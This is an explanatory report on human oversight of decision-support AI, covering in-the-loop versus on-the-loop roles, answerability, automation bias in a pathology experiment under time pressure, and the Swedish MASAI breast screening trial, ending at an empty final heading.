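# Augmented intelligence and automated decision-making in health care, recruitment and criminal justice: who answers for the decision

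## Systems that advise and systems that decide

Hospitals, employers, police forces and courts use software in decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job interview, what treatment a patient receives and whether a defendant is released before trial. Sometimes the software informs an expert who makes the decision, and sometimes it makes the decision itself, even when the organisation has named a person as the decision-maker.

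An employer might use software in three ways when turning down a job applicant. The software might summarise the application and mark which requirements it meets before a recruiter reads it and decides. It might propose a rejection, which a recruiter has to approve before the email goes out. Or it might schedule the rejection itself, so that the email goes out at the end of the day unless a recruiter watching the queue stops it. The applicant reads the same email in each case, but the arrangements differ in what happens if the recruiter goes home sick. No rejection goes out that day if the software only advises or needs approval, but every rejection in the queue goes out if the recruiter only has a veto.

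### Augmented intelligence and automated decision-making

Augmented intelligence is the use of AI to inform a human expert who makes the decision. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, traces the idea to a 1962 article by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to make people better at working through complex problems. Koon distinguishes two kinds of tool that are both called decision support. One kind supplies evidence for and against a hypothesis the user is considering and leaves the conclusion open. The other, which Koon calls "recommend and defend", offers a conclusion with an explanation. Koon prefers the first kind because a ready-made recommendation can lead people to rely on the tool too much or too little, and the explanation doesn't necessarily help them understand the problem better.

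The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, adopted a policy on augmented intelligence in 2018. Medical Xpress' *AMA adopts policy on augmented intelligence* (2018) explains that "augmented" suits these tools better than "artificial" because they should enhance the decisions of physicians and patients. The current definition, in the AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, centres on AI's "assistive role" and on a design that enhances human intelligence rather than replacing it. More than 80% of physicians now report using AI in their work, double the rate of 2023. In June 2026 the AMA adopted further policies under which AI should assist, not decide autonomously. The policies also oppose replacing a physician's review with autonomous or semi-autonomous systems when insurers decide what to cover.

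The American Medical Association represents doctors, whose judgement the software might displace, so its choice of the word "augmented" is partly a claim about who ought to be in charge. The word also describes only how the tool was designed. Software designed to assist can still end up deciding cases if the expert who receives its output stops looking at anything else.

Automated decision-making covers that situation. It means a decision about a person that a system takes without meaningful human involvement, and "meaningful" rules out people who are merely present. Someone has to consider the case, and has to have the authority, discretion and competence to change the outcome before it applies. To approve a system's output without considering whether it is right is rubber-stamping, and it leaves the decision automated whatever the paperwork shows. (European data protection law has its own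 test of a solely automated decision.)

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, takes much the same view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that human supervision doesn't necessarily stop a decision from being automated. If the human accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is automated in effect, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". One of the paper's examples is a tool that Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, deployed in 2017. The tool gave each suspect a risk score, a number or category estimating how likely they were to reoffend. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. This doesn't prove that they had stopped using their own judgement, since they may have reached the same conclusions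 independently. The EDPS therefore doesn't call every recommendation an automated decision. It asks organisations to presume automation wherever their staff rely heavily on the recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly.

### In the loop and on the loop

Two older terms describe the person's role. A human is in the loop when no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, and on the loop when the system acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. Both terms have long been used in the debate about autonomous weapons, and people use them loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) note that computer scientists use "human in the loop" for a person who labels training examples for a learning system, and also for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

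Baum and Laux propose distinguishing a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role in the decision, rather than by their position. A person in the loop is constitutive of the decision, meaning that the process cannot produce one without their contribution. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. A person on the loop is corrective and more like a switch, because the process produces decisions without them but they can step in to prevent, change or override one.

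The difference is easy to miss on a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role has changed in kind. At level 6, the suggestion goes ahead even if a recruiter is off sick and doesn't respond.

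A recruiter who reads a summary or must click "approve" is in the loop, while one who watches the queue is on it. A compulsory sign-off counts as in the loop even if it has become routine. The answer also depends on which decision is being considered. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter opens the top 50 and picks ten people to interview. The recruiter is in the loop for the choice among those 50 but at best on the loop for the other 950, and only if they could realistically have scrolled further down. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes the related point that a system often exercises its authority before any final choice, at the stage where "merit becomes a score".

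When a person reviews the decision also matters. Someone who can stop the email before it is sent can change the outcome for this applicant, whereas a weekly review of the logs can lead to software changes that help only later applicants.

None of this settles who decides, because a person can be a gate, so that nothing happens without them, and still make no difference to what happens. If a recruiter approves every proposal, no applicant is rejected without the recruiter's approval, but the recruiter has no influence over which applicants are rejected. Baum and Laux accept that a person who must click "approve", and does so without judgement, is no overseer, and that a monitor with a real capacity to intervene may protect people better. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person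 influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that by default ignores what the human does.

Human monitors, however, have a poor record. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with industrial disasters, argues that people employed as backups to automation are generally ineffective, because someone who isn't in active control grows complacent and loses track of the situation. This observation dates back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation. Monitors do better than a rubber stamp only where the organisation gives them information to judge the system's output and a reason to stay alert.

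### What it takes to answer for a decision

A person is answerable for a decision if others can call on that person to explain it and can impose professional or legal consequences for it. Philosophers sometimes separate these two conditions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defines being answerable as only being open to a demand for reasons, with blame as a further step that a good justification or excuse can block. Political scientists include the consequences in their definition. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) sets out a general definition in which a person is accountable to a forum that must be able to ask what they did, discuss the answer with them, and impose a sanction. For a recruiter, the forum might be an employer or a tribunal, and for a doctor, a licensing board or a court.

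It is fair to ask a person to answer for a decision only if they were in a position to make it. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is morally responsible if they have enough causal power over the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, and control their own actions. To be effective, the overseer also needs intentions that fit the role. In practice, a person who is to answer for a decision needs knowledge of the case, time, authority to depart from the system's output, and exposure to consequences.

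A person overseeing a system needs to know more than its output. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work, describes staff who pass on a system's approvals and refusals to customers. One of them knew that the system had approved one person and denied another in a very similar situation, but could offer little explanation. It is easier to check whether the overseer has enough time. A recruiter who clears 400 proposed rejections in an hour has nine seconds for each, which may be enough to confirm that a required licence is missing but not to assess a career. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists available time among the organisational factors behind effective oversight, so a shortage of time should be attributed to the employer before the recruiter.

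People can have the power to override a system on paper but not in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisors were formally allowed to change the category. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advisors had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do this, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Fear can also stop advisors from overriding the system, since they look bad if it later proves right.

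People responsible for a decision need to face consequences for getting it wrong. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. But their performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, so they faced consequences for being slow rather than for being wrong, and many processed notices without proper review.

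A person is causally responsible if their act or omission changed the outcome, professionally responsible if they have to meet the standards of an occupation, and legally responsible if a court or statute makes them liable. These responsibilities can conflict for the same person. *Explainability matters* (2025) considers a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an opaque system. If the doctor follows it, no liability arises when it is right, and the manufacturer may share the liability or take on all of it when it is wrong. Following the system is therefore legally safer for the doctor, even when the system isn't very accurate, but the patient would be better off with a doctor who used full discretion and kept to professional standards. This analysis is about incentives and does not show how doctors actually behave.

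The AMA's policies, reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), are meant to reunite these responsibilities. With few exceptions, they call for a "qualified human in the loop" who can intervene or override, meaning a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. Under the policies, developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses. If an institution mandates a system and the mandate prevents anyone from reducing the risk, the institution should carry all of the liability. Physicians who neither knew nor had reason to know of a problem should carry none. These are an interested party's positions, not law, but they follow the principle that liability goes to whoever was best placed to know of the harm and prevent it.

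People seem to feel less responsible for a decision when they had no choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to respond. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six selectable or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with more, but having six rather than two made no significant difference. Participants could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, presumably because rejecting them resolved nothing. Someone with an "approve" button and no workable alternative is in much the same position as the participants with one selectable action.

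In the same experiment, decisions became more accurate only in the group that had no choice, which is awkward for anyone who favours human choice. This is partly due to the design, in which the support never ruled out the correct action. The participants were also lay people with no real drone at stake, and Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were.

### The moral crumple zone

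People who are exposed to blame for a decision but lack the knowledge, time or authority to question it can be held responsible even though they had little control. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame.

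Elish's main cases come from nuclear power and aviation. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators shut off pumps that would have cooled it. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. Managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks. The press blamed human error. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, which fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where the crew mainly monitors. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Elish argues, in substance, that control had come to be shared among many actors without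 responsibility being shared in the same way.

Elish allows that the operators were partly at fault, but argues that the coverage treated them as the only cause. Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer, partly because months of inquiry had already established the fault by the time the press took an interest. Elish sets legal liability aside. The argument rests on a few well-known accidents and American coverage of them, so it identifies a pattern to look for but doesn't show how common that pattern is.

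Later writers have found it in AI. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on drone swarms in disaster response, ties it to rubber-stamping and gives the example of an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category they had no means to check. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the human in the loop as a device that shifts liability to users and contractors while the providers disclaim harm. The customer-facing staff in *From Tool to Agent* faced a milder version of the same problem, since they had to answer for decisions they did not make and could not fix.

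### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Someone with time, information and authority can still follow a system when they shouldn't. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where they act on bad guidance. A recruiter makes an error of commission by rejecting an applicant because the system flagged a missing certificate, when the certificate is in the file.

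A good system can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that reported more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds the research divided on whether time pressure increases the effect.

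The opposite failure is to dismiss good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the term to work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015. Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly as overreliance. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy with members of the public on a target identification task, and found that the cadets' trust in an algorithm was better calibrated. Training may be the reason, though the researchers say they can't prove it.

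An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that people override. The rate means little by itself, because people can override too rarely or too often. A recruiter who overrides 2% of proposals may be approving the rest without checking them, or may be carefully checking a very good system, and we need other measures to tell which.

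The questions to ask a hospital, employer, police force or court are therefore fairly concrete. Who actually made the decision, regardless of who signed it? How long did that person have to decide, and what could they see besides the system's output? How often did they depart from that output? When a decision turned out to be wrong, did the person who answered for it have the power to decide differently?

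## Pathologists working with AI advice under time pressure

Anyone who must answer for a decision needs time to make it, and time is easier to vary in an experiment than authority or exposure to blame. Emely Rosbach, a researcher at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, led an experiment with 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) published the first results in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, and two further papers analysed the same data.

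### Estimating tumour cells

The participants had to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Counting them is more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree. The task is hard partly because the estimate concerns the number of cells, not the area they cover. Epithelial cells, which make up many tumours, are much larger than inflammatory cells, so a tumour can fill most of an image and still account for a minority of its cells.

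The estimate matters because doctors use genetic tests on tumour samples to choose cancer treatments, and each test needs a minimum share of tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist puts a sample above that threshold when only 15% of its cells are tumour cells, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Underestimating the share usually does less harm.

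Each participant assessed 20 images of breast and colorectal tissue without AI advice and, two weeks later, assessed the same images with it. The screen showed the AI's percentage next to the tissue, with an example of a cell the AI had classified as tumour and one it had not. In each round, ten images had a ten-second countdown. After 7.5 seconds the tissue and any advice blurred, but participants could still enter an estimate late.

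The wrong advice came from a real cell-detection model, which the researchers trained on one collection of images and applied to images from three. The model was very accurate on about half of the images but made large errors, in both directions, on many of the others, because the other collections differed from the one it was trained on. A hospital could have the same problem with a model trained on another laboratory's slides.

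### How often wrong advice prevailed

AI advice reduced participants' average error in estimating the true percentage from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. The improvement from the AI was statistically significant, but the overall effect of the countdown wasn't.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias only if the participant had originally put the sample on the correct side of the 25% threshold, the AI put it on the wrong side, and the participant then switched to the wrong side. This excludes people who followed wrong advice but would have made the same mistake alone. Automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, correct advice led the participant to abandon a wrong answer.

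The 7% understates the risk in one respect, because the 560 estimates include those in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start, where this kind of error couldn't occur. The rate must have been higher among the remaining estimates. Harmful switches also outnumbered helpful ones, 38 to 29, even though the average error fell. An AI can bring estimates closer to the truth on average and still move estimates for some samples near the threshold to the wrong side of it.

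However, some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who says 22% one week might say 28% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens.

Automation bias occurred in 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the final estimates missed the truth by 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for both claims is thin. With 19 cases on each side and a wide spread of errors, the 8-point gap has a standard error of roughly 6, so it could easily be due to chance. A moderate effect on frequency could also go undetected with so few cases.

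There is better evidence that participants relied more on the AI when short of time. The researchers scored how far each assisted estimate had moved from the participant's original answer towards the AI's, on a scale of 0 (advice ignored) to 1 (advice adopted). The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

### How an estimate moves towards a wrong number

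*Stuck on Suggestions*, the 2026 paper on this experiment, treats the shift as a case of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one meets. Its model describes the assisted estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (weight on own estimate × own estimate) + (weight on AI × AI value) + a constant

| Cases | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI value |
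|---|---|---|
| All assisted estimates | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without the countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With the countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the participant | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the participant | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Suppose that 15% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. A pathologist working alone estimates 20%, which is a little high but correctly below the 25% threshold. The AI estimates 50%. If we leave out the constant, the weights without the countdown give 0.57 × 20 + 0.41 × 50, or about 32%, and those with the countdown give 0.50 × 20 + 0.48 × 50, or 34%. Both results are above the threshold, so both count as automation bias, but the error is larger under time pressure. Severity could therefore rise while frequency stayed the same. However, the extra error in this example is only 2 points, so the change in weights is far too small to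 explain the 8-point gap in the experiment.

Without the AI, the pathologist in the example would have judged the sample unsuitable for sequencing. The pathologist didn't simply accept the AI's answer, though, and a log of overrides might well record a disagreement, since 34% is 16 points below the AI's figure.

A countdown could lead pathologists to give more weight to the AI's estimate. They can read the AI's number almost instantly, but they have to examine cells to find evidence against it. A pathologist with ten seconds would look at fewer cells and form a vaguer impression, and so have less reason to move away from the number. The pathologist may start near the number, correct it until the result seems plausible, and then stop. With less time, the correction would stop sooner and leave more of the AI's error in the final estimate.

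The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this kind of insufficient adjustment in 1974. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time reduces it when the starting point is an AI prediction. They had 47 online workers predict whether students would pass a course, told them that the AI was 85% accurate, and reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. Extra time made little difference on the other trials, where they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time.

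Rosbach and colleagues didn't record where their participants looked, but there is some evidence from radiology that AI advice can make people look less at an image even without a countdown. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study with a test set of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. When the AI missed a cancer, radiologists looked at the image less, and their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

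Giving more weight to the AI isn't necessarily a mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research suggesting that a rational person would move about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice, but that people typically move only about 30% of the way. The participants' own estimates also got worse under the countdown, which is a reason to rely more on another estimate. They gave the AI much less weight, 0.30, when it was further from the truth than they were. But even that weight would move the pathologist in the example from 20% to about 28%, which is over the threshold.

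### When the pathologist and the AI are both wrong

The count of automation bias leaves out cases in which the participant was already wrong and the AI agreed, which *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) calls false confirmation. The study looked at estimates that were wrong by more than 5 points both before and after the advice. It compared 78 cases in which the AI was within 15 points of the participant's original estimate and wrong in the same direction with 139 cases in which the AI was more than 15 points away from that estimate.

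When the AI made the same error as the participant, its estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, compared with 0.25 for the participant's own. When the AI's estimate was further from the participant's, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the AI agreed with their mistake, rating their confidence at 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 when it did not.

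We should be careful with these weights, because when two numbers are close together, it's hard to tell statistically which one the final estimate follows. The analysis also includes only cases that ended badly, so we can't use it to estimate how often agreement reassured someone who was right.

When a pathologist and an AI agree, their agreement is good evidence only if they could have gone wrong separately, and a badly stained slide might mislead both. People seem to overlook this. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists treated the AI's predictions and their own information as statistically independent. But the radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, and having the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. So clinicians don't generally over-rely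 on AI, even if they are too reassured when it agrees with them.

Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse, but the effect weakened. Without the countdown, each additional 10 points between the AI's value and the original estimate was associated with 6.5 more points between the AI's value and the final estimate. With the countdown, the figure was 5.6. Participants in a hurry stayed closer to the AI's value even when it differed from their own estimate, so agreement made less difference. The researchers suggest that general reliance on the AI had begun to displace the preference for advice that confirms one's own view.

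### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* groups them into four bands, from under five years to over 15, and each step up lowered the reliance score by 0.06, an effect as large as that of the countdown. Self-efficacy, measured as confidence in the unaided estimates, lowered reliance by 0.03 per point on a five-point scale, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Confidence in the assisted estimates raised reliance by 0.08 per point. People may follow the AI more because it reassures them, or feel reassured because they followed it.

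A 2025 study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, found a similar pattern. It used an automation-bias score, where anything above 1 means the AI is misleading clinicians. The score fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years' experience.

Experience doesn't reliably protect against wrong AI advice, however. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, which may help explain why the drop was so much larger than any in the pathology experiment. Experience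 can also do harm, since people who rely less on an AI may reject its advice when it is right.

### How far the pathology results go

The 28 participants came from the researchers' professional network and worked online, without the patient's history or the other slides they might normally consult. No patient's treatment depended on their answers. In a real laboratory, time pressure comes from the number of samples waiting rather than a time limit on each one, and it can last for a whole shift. The examples of cells shown with the AI's number may also have increased trust in it. All of the findings concern one task, in which an error of a few points often doesn't matter unless it crosses the threshold.

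The lack of a group that repeated the task alone also affects the anchoring results. A pathologist who looks at the tissue again tends to move towards the truth, and a reasonably good AI will also be near it. The final estimates would therefore resemble the AI's to some extent even if the participants had ignored it, so the weights probably overstate its influence. This matters less for comparing timed and untimed estimates, because it affects both.

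### Whether the advice should come first

Rosbach's participants could see the AI's number while they formed their assisted estimates. An employer could instead have staff commit to an answer before they see any advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared the two arrangements in an experiment with 316 online participants. For 20 minutes, participants used written rules to choose a medicine for each of a series of imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. Some participants worked against timers, including one with a recommended time of one minute per alien.

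Among participants who saw the AI's advice before answering, time pressure raised the rate at which they matched its wrong or second-best answers (over-reliance) from 41% to 59%. Showing the advice first still gave the better trade-off between speed and accuracy on average under time pressure. Participants took 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 55 when they answered before seeing the advice, and were about as accurate (74% compared with 76%).

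The average result did not apply equally to everyone. Swaroop and colleagues divided the participants into those who over-relied on the advice more and those who over-relied less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who over-relied more got 55% right when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The others were about as accurate either way and faster with the advice first. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the participants were lay people solving puzzles that required no prior knowledge, but it suggests that no single arrangement is best for everyone. Each person's tendency to over-rely was fairly stable during the experiment, but personality questionnaires hardly predicted it, so an employer would have to watch how people actually use the advice.

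Swaroop and colleagues also ran an earlier experiment in which 159 participants each alternated between timed and untimed work. People who had worked with timers kept up their pace after the timers were removed. Participants in Rosbach's experiment also alternated, and some began with the countdown, so that experiment may underestimate the effect of time pressure.

It is less clear that clinicians benefit from answering before seeing the advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which radiologists followed deliberately falsified advice in 36.1% of cases when it came before their own reading and in 33.9% when it came after.

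The effect of time pressure may also depend on what it cuts short. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, contrast Rastogi's results with an experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people answered before seeing the advice and were more likely to keep their first answer when they had less time. In both experiments, hurried participants stayed near whatever had come first. But Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 lay people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, again before seeing the advice. The system's advice improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds, probably because the photographs had disappeared by the time the advice appeared and participants had little evidence of their own. An earlier version of the experiment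 with easier faces found no significant effect.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians on simulated emergencies involving injured children. The clinicians listened to a report of about 90 seconds and had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a screen summarised the patient's information and then, at the end of the report, displayed recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high in these cases as with no AI support. A summary without recommendations made no significant difference.

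Unlike many of Rosbach's pathologists, these clinicians had usually made up their minds before the advice appeared. They changed a correct initial answer in only 2 of the 31 cases where wrong advice contradicted it, and a wrong initial answer in 15 of the 66 cases where correct advice contradicted it. Even in a hurry, they were more willing to accept good advice than bad, but they left most of their mistakes uncorrected. Every case had a time limit, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have corrected more mistakes with longer to think.

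## Breast screening in which AI sets how many radiologists read a scan

In the experiments above, every case went to a clinician, who could use the AI's advice or ignore it. An AI can also determine how much attention clinicians give a case. In the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), an AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but radiologists decided which women to call back for further tests.

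### Ordinary double reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. Radiologists in a screening programme read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, so they can easily overlook one that does. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the first report from MASAI, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

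In Germany the two radiologists work independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*. In Skåne, the region of southern Sweden where MASAI took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. Either can refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look at it again and decide whether to recall the woman. This takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

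### The trial's procedure

Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. The invitation letters described the trial, and 172 women opted out. Sixteen radiologists read the scans, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system's calibration should have put about a tenth of scans in the top category, but only 7.2% scored 10. About 92% of the women in the AI group therefore had a single reader. (The AI failed to score a few scans, which went to ordinary double reading.)

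The radiologists also saw the score. For scans scoring 8 or more, the AI marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists turned these marks on only after reading the scan without them. The system flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists always made the final decision on recall.

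Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Knowing that cancer is very rare among low-scoring scans should lead them to recall fewer healthy women, and knowing that it is much more common among high-scoring scans should help them miss fewer cancers.

### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round.

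| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than double reading, with 44% fewer readings. The recall rate was 2.1%, compared with 1.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

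Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because a cancer that a radiologist overlooks may be found between screenings. The trial did not show that the number of interval cancers fell, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases" and a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the researchers narrowly met their aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

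Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, a statistically significant difference, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. The difference in the share of cancers caught needs some care, because random assignment should have produced groups with about the same number of cancers, yet the totals, including interval cancers, were 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds.

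Chance may explain part of the remaining 65. Others may be cancers that double reading will find at the next round, in which case the AI group benefited from an earlier diagnosis. Some may never have caused harm, so treating them would have been unnecessary. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring about unnecessary treatment, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that Lång's team plans to study the next screening round.

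### What the AI advised and what it decided

The AI's recommendations on recall were only advisory, and the radiologists often rejected them. Despite their instructions, they recalled 38.9% of the women whose scans the AI had flagged as extra high risk. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, they recalled 189 of the 490 with this flag, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Hernström and colleagues credit this selectiveness with keeping false positives low. To judge the overrides fully, we would also need to know how many of the flagged women who were not recalled turned out to have cancer.

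The AI score determined how many radiologists read a scan, according to a cut-off the researchers had chosen in advance. No radiologist looked at a scan with a score of 6 and judged that one reader was enough for that woman. This was a decision about the patient, because she lost a check that she would otherwise have had and that sometimes finds a cancer. It was also automated, because nobody considered her case before it took effect. She would not have known that only one radiologist had read her scan, because the examination itself is the same either way, as Lund University points out.

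A single reader could still get a second opinion by referring a scan to a consensus meeting. That puts the reader on the loop for the allocation, but only for scans the reader finds doubtful. A second reader is most useful when the first has seen nothing wrong, and the first would have no reason to refer those scans.

One could object that health services routinely allocate care by general rules. Sweden invites women under 55 for screening every 18 months and older women every two years, without a doctor deciding each case. The cut-off in MASAI is also a general rule, and the people who set it can defend it. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women with a score of 10 and about one for every 5,000 with a score of 7 or less, so it makes sense to have a second radiologist read the scans most likely to show cancer.

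But while anyone can check an age rule against a date of birth, checking a low score requires someone to read the scan again, which is the work the score is meant to save. And the figure of one in 5,000 counts only the cancers that the single readers noticed.

The trial also compared a whole package with double reading, so we can't isolate the effect of removing the second reader. A health service could keep both radiologists and add the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a consensus conference even if neither had flagged it. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled the UK programme and found that two radiologists plus AI produced the largest health gain per woman but weren't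 cost-effective, while replacing both radiologists with AI probably gave the best value for money. Removing a reader therefore gives up some of the AI's benefit to save radiologists' time. That may well be right where radiologists are scarce, but the health service makes that choice, not the radiologist.

### Who answers for a cancer that a single reader missed

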